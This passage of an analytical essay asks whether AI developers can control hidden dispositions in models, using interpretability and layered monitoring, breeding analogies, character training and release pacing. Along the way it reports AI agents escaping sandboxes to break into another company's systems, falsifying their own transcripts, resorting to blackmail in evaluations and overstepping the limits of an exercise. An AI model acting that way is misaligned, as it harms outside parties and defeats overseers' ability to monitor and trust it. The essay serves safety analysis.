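Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability could well provide evidence that a model is deceptive, but that a search that finds nothing offers little reassurance because researchers might have missed something. He was writing in a personal capacity and arguing against a view he used to hold, that interpretability might be the only realistic way to make sure advanced AI is not deceptive. The argument for that view is that a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but its computations would be harder to fake. Nanda replied that people who reason this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, since tools for reading activations also miss things and researchers rarely have a correct answer to check them against.

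Nanda still wanted developers to use these tools, as one layer of defence among several. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of bad models and activation readings miss 30%. If their errors are unrelated, only 6% of bad models escape both. If the readings tend to miss the same models as the tests, as many as 20% could escape both, and the readings would then add nothing. A less accurate second method can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors have different causes from those of the tests.

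Layers also make it possible to use tools that need little compute but are error-prone. Imagine that 100 of 10 million conversations contain serious misconduct. A probe that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. A developer would not shut down a model on such evidence, but could have a slower monitor that uses more compute examine only the flagged conversations. If it filtered out 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, people would have to read about 180 conversations, 81 of which would contain misconduct.

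How reliable the layers have to be depends on the danger. To stop a disposition from becoming more common, a test has to catch only enough carriers to cancel their advantage at the gate. In the earlier example, that meant catching a third of them, which an imperfect reading could do. If one undetected model could cause a catastrophe, catching a third, or even 94%, is not enough. Nanda was considering the second kind of danger, and doubted that any current approach would be highly reliable against systems far more capable than people.

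### Whether gatekeepers would act on what they found

Reading a model's internals can help gatekeepers only if they do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from the independent evaluator METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which consisted largely of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

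Henry found that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR also had no way to query the model afterwards. Henry concludes that, as far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's internals. He accepts that the available tools were immature. But OpenAI's ordinary monitor, which reads written reasoning, wasn't running either, and OpenAI says it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

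Pig breeding shows what can happen once a reliable test exists. Breeders who selected for lean, heavily muscled pigs also spread porcine stress syndrome. Fright or exhaustion can make an affected pig's muscles stiffen and its temperature rise until it dies, and the meat is often pale and watery. From the 1970s breeders tested piglets with the anaesthetic halothane, which made affected ones go rigid, but most carriers, which have only one copy of the mutation responsible, passed. In 1991 Fujii and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had identified the mutation, in a gene that controls calcium release in muscle, and a DNA test could then find the carriers.

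Many breeding companies used the test to remove the mutation from their herds. Others kept it in some of the lines that father pigs for slaughter, because pigs with one copy have leaner carcasses and seldom collapse. They could now breed so that few pigs got two copies, which would have been difficult with the halothane test.

Some American Quarter Horses have hyperkalaemic periodic paralysis, a disease in which a defective channel in the muscle cells causes attacks of trembling and weakness, and sometimes collapse or death. One copy of the mutation is enough to cause it. Affected horses tend to have the bulging muscles that do well in halter classes, where judges assess a horse's build, and the mutation spread through the descendants of a very successful stallion named Impressive. Researchers identified the mutation in 1992. In 1994, Naylor reported in the *Journal of the American Veterinary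 Medical Association* that show judges favoured affected horses.

*Integrative Advances in Equine Genomics From Reference Assemblies to Evolutionary History* describes stopping or restricting breeding from affected and carrier animals as a common response to single-gene diseases in horses. *Humoral immune responses and adverse effects of inactivated West Nile virus*, a vaccine study, mentions that the American Quarter Horse Association now includes genetic tests for an inherited paralysis and several other diseases in registration. But the association did not begin refusing foals with two copies of the paralysis mutation until 2007, 15 years after the mutation was discovered, and it continued to register foals with one copy, although they can have attacks too. A survey published in 2009 found the mutation much more common among halter horses than in the breed as a whole.

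Different incentives probably explain why the pig defect declined so much more readily than the horse defect. Pig producers lost money on dead animals and poor meat, whereas owners of show horses won prizes for the muscles that came with the disease. The DNA tests can't explain the difference, because both groups of breeders got one at about the same time. Neither group could separate the benefit from the harm, because in each case one mutation seems to cause both.

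If an AI developer reads a model's internals and finds a disposition that loses customers, it has good reason to remove it. It has less reason to remove one that comes with high scores and that customers never notice, much like the owner of a prize-winning horse. Gray Swan's results suggest that some developers already release models with faults that can be found without interpretability.

By the definition used here, the Quarter Horse breeders had control over the disease once they could test for it. It persisted because enough of them cared more about keeping the muscles than preventing the attacks. Interpretability could give AI gatekeepers the same sort of control. Letting a bad disposition spread would then be their decision, but other people would need to know the results to hold them responsible for it. A buyer can ask for a horse's genetic test, but a customer choosing an AI model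 usually has no comparable document to ask for. The FAR.AI researchers would like laboratories to be more open even about how they look for deception.

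## Control that does not depend on seeing the trait

Gatekeepers who can't detect a disposition may still be able to do something about it. They can train models in ways that make it less likely to arise, or limit how many models people use and how quickly new ones are released.

Training is the more direct challenge to premise 4, that hidden dispositions spread independently of what gatekeepers want. Suppose a board wants candour, its developers train for it, and the training also works on behaviour that nobody checks. Fewer of the resulting models will then leave out bad news than if the board had not cared, so the board has control in the sense used here.

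### Shaping a model's character

Anthropic starts from a written specification, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude. The document affects a model only through training material, much of which existing Claude models produce. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), they write texts that help a model understand the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, and responses in line with its values, and they rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material.

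This kind of character training aims at general traits such as honesty rather than correct behaviour in a list of situations. If the persona selection model is right and models pick up traits in clusters, a model with a more honest character should also be more honest in situations its training never covered.

Developers can also start earlier, by changing the text from which a model first learns language. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect, and these models are small by current standards, but the size of the drop suggests that developers have a lot of influence before they compare finished models.

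The method is vulnerable where it relies on models to interpret the constitution. If Claude misunderstands part of it, the examples Claude writes may teach its successor the same mistake, and Claude's rankings may reward that mistake.

### How well the training carries over

Anthropic tested this on its agentic misalignment evaluation, which includes the scenarios where earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail. Training a model to behave well in similar dilemmas made it misbehave less often on the evaluation, but did not improve its results on separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

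Training data that was less similar to the evaluation worked better. In one dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and the assistant gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice improved the evaluation score as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the evaluation. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, although neither was related to the test scenarios.

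So what a model learns from such training can extend to situations that look very different. The results can't show how far it extends, because the researchers could only count improvements in situations they could check. Written intentions also don't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite its guidelines, and Claude Mythos 5 overstepped the limits of its hacking exercise despite Anthropic's work on its character.

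### Trusting a method beyond what it has been tested on

Developers choose training methods by their results, but they see only some of those results. When a developer tries 50 mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best audit scores, that choice is another gate. The chosen mixture may also affect the model in ways the audit didn't measure.

An engineer can't load a bridge's steel beams until they break, so the engineer breaks samples from the same batch and trusts the beams on that evidence. A developer can do something similar with dispositions it can't observe. Suppose it picks 20 traits that it can measure, keeps them out of its training data, trains for good character in general, and then finds that 18 of the 20 have improved. If a hidden disposition resembles those 20, the method has roughly a nine in ten chance of improving it too.

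How closely a hidden trait resembles the 20 measured ones depends on why it is hidden. A fault that nobody has thought to test for may otherwise be just like the measured traits, so trusting the method seems reasonable. Trusting it seems less reasonable for a disposition to behave differently when nothing suggests a test. The developer measured all 20 traits in tests, and this disposition is hidden because tests don't bring it out.

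Developers can narrow that gap by training a model to show a disposition only when given a certain cue, applying their method without the cue, and then checking whether the cue still triggers the disposition. Dubiński and colleagues did roughly this with one method, training on 10,000 good conversations, and the cue still triggered misaligned answers. Character training might do better, but developers would have to test it the same way before relying on it for triggered behaviour.

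Even an imperfect method gives some control. Suppose 10% of a developer's models would have a hidden habit of omitting bad news if the developer didn't care, and training for candour reduces this to 4%. The developer's wishes then account for a difference of six percentage points. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about every hidden disposition. It still holds at the release decision, where the developer cannot tell the 4% of models that still have the habit from the rest.

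### Limiting exposure, speed and scale

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A hidden disposition gives no such warning, but developers can also restrict models without waiting for one.

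| Measure | What it limits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Running fewer copies | The scale of the harm | One failure is enough for a catastrophe |
| Releasing in stages | Exposure while the developer is still learning about the model | Nobody notices the fault at any stage |
| Keeping several unlike models in use | The share of users that one fault can reach | The models have the fault in common |
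| Waiting before using a model to build others | The speed at which a fault can pass to new models | The fault stays unnoticed for longer than the wait |
| Withdrawing a model | How long the fault can do harm | Other people already have the weights |
| Refusing to build or release it | All of the above | Another developer builds something similar |

All these measures except refusal leave an approved model with all its dispositions. They can still reduce harm considerably, but how much depends on how people discover faults.

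The model in the earlier example failed ten times a day, for a total of 540 failures before its developer noticed. A staged release that started with 1% of users would have reduced that total to about five, if the developer had noticed after the same number of days. But if the developer notices only after the fiftieth failure, a staged release just spreads the same 50 failures over 500 days instead of five.

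Variety among models makes it less likely that every customer is exposed to a hidden fault, but more likely that some are. If every customer uses the same model, and it has a 10% chance of carrying the fault, there is a 10% chance that everyone is exposed. With ten independently built models, each serving a tenth of the customers, it is almost impossible for everyone to be exposed, but the chance that at least one model has the fault rises to 65%. Variety therefore helps with a fault like biased advice, which does most damage when everybody gets the same bias, but makes things worse if a single faulty model could cause a disaster.

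Real models are also less independent than this, because developers train them on much of the same text. Boudry argues that many selectors with different tastes make AIs less likely to converge on one dangerous type. In a passage he quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry that later selectors can undo the work of earlier ones, for example when a platform picks models for engagement after a developer has picked them for docility. Differences in taste protect against a hidden disposition only if they affect its spread. If all the selectors want capable models and the disposition accompanies capability, they will all spread it.

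### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced several such restrictions on 30 November 2026. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, according to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

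Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls this an experiment, and Amodei has said the period could grow. He proposes that legislation initially require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might unfold, estimated the delays these steps would produce. Lifland (2026) gives the medians in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

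| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was meaningful, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on their later training anyway.

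These estimates concern speed, but for hidden dispositions it matters more whether people would discover anything during the wait. Recent cases suggest that 14 days is short. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and seven months to find one of its hacking incidents. A 90-day wait might have been long enough for the first two. The 14-day rule also applies only to capabilities research, so a new model could presumably start writing alignment data for its successor immediately.

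A fixed waiting period has one advantage over most safety rules, because it applies even if every test looks clean. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block models that present an unacceptable risk, but officials could use that power only if they had evidence of risk. Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research to blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A cap would also apply whether or not anyone had found a fault.

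### Gates on replication

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists safeguards that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose for each stage of the evolutionary process. To control replication, a human would have to approve any step by which an AI deploys or hosts itself. To control heredity, reviewers would trace the origins of adapters (small sets of parameters added to a model) and merges (combinations of several models' weights). To change what selection favours, routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. They also propose licensing, audits and staged releases.

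Requiring approval for every copy limits the number of models and determines who is responsible for them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the team's view that control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Such control would prevent escape, but gatekeepers could still approve a million copies of a model with a fault they didn't know about. Deception tests would affect which dispositions spread, but only by penalising the deception they detect.

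Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records that cover instructions, memories, tools, adapters, merges and reward models, and to issue agents in signed versions that they can revoke. Once somebody discovers a fault in one model, the developer can use these records to find every model that might have inherited it, and withdraw or examine them all, although the records don't expose hidden faults on their own.

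Gatekeepers who refuse a model because of a fault they can't see also give up its visible benefits. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but distrusts general appeals to precaution. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth from vitamin A deficiency. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

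### A ban, a lucky guess and a telltale sign

A gatekeeper who bans every model for fear of hidden dispositions controls those dispositions by the definition, because none of them spreads and some would have if the gatekeeper hadn't minded them. But the ban also leaves no models to use, just as a breeder who lets no dog mate will soon have no dogs.

The number of approved models with a disposition equals the number of approved models multiplied by the share of them that have it. A gatekeeper who can only approve or refuse every model controls how many are approved, and can reduce the total to zero with the ban. If they approve the models, they have no control over the share that have the disposition. Premise 4 therefore has to be about that share, because a gatekeeper can make it false of the total by refusing every model.

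The firm that chose between two models with identical test results might have picked the candid one by luck, but that would not have given its board any control. A good record doesn't prove control either. If 10% of candidates have a hidden fault, a gatekeeper with no control over it still has a 59% chance of five clean releases in a row. Conversely, the developer whose training reduced the risk from 10% to 4% had some control, even if its next model had the fault.

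The hardest case for premise 4 is a visible sign that usually accompanies the hidden trait. Suppose the same training data teaches some models to leave out bad news and to use few numbers in their answers. Of 100 candidates, ten leave out bad news. Eight of those ten use few numbers, as do nine of the other 90. The gatekeepers know that the two habits are connected and can count the numbers in an answer, but they can't detect the omissions.

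| What the gatekeepers want | Which models they approve | Share that leave out bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | The 83 that use many numbers | 2.4% |
| Neither candour nor its absence | All 100 | 10% |
| Reports without bad news | The 17 that use few numbers | 47% |

The omissions don't cause the shortage of numbers, so they don't affect anything the gatekeepers record. They therefore count as hidden under the strict definition, yet their spread clearly depends on what the gatekeepers want. So a disposition can be hidden and still be partly under control, and the stronger its connection with the sign, the greater the control. Premise 5 still holds, because the gatekeepers' wishes are what affect the spread.

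This kind of control works only as long as the connection holds, and developers may break that connection if they train models to use more numbers. Somebody must also have discovered the connection, which requires detecting the omissions in at least a few models by some other method. The early Dalmatian breeders couldn't treat spots as a warning sign, because nobody had yet tested the dogs' urine.
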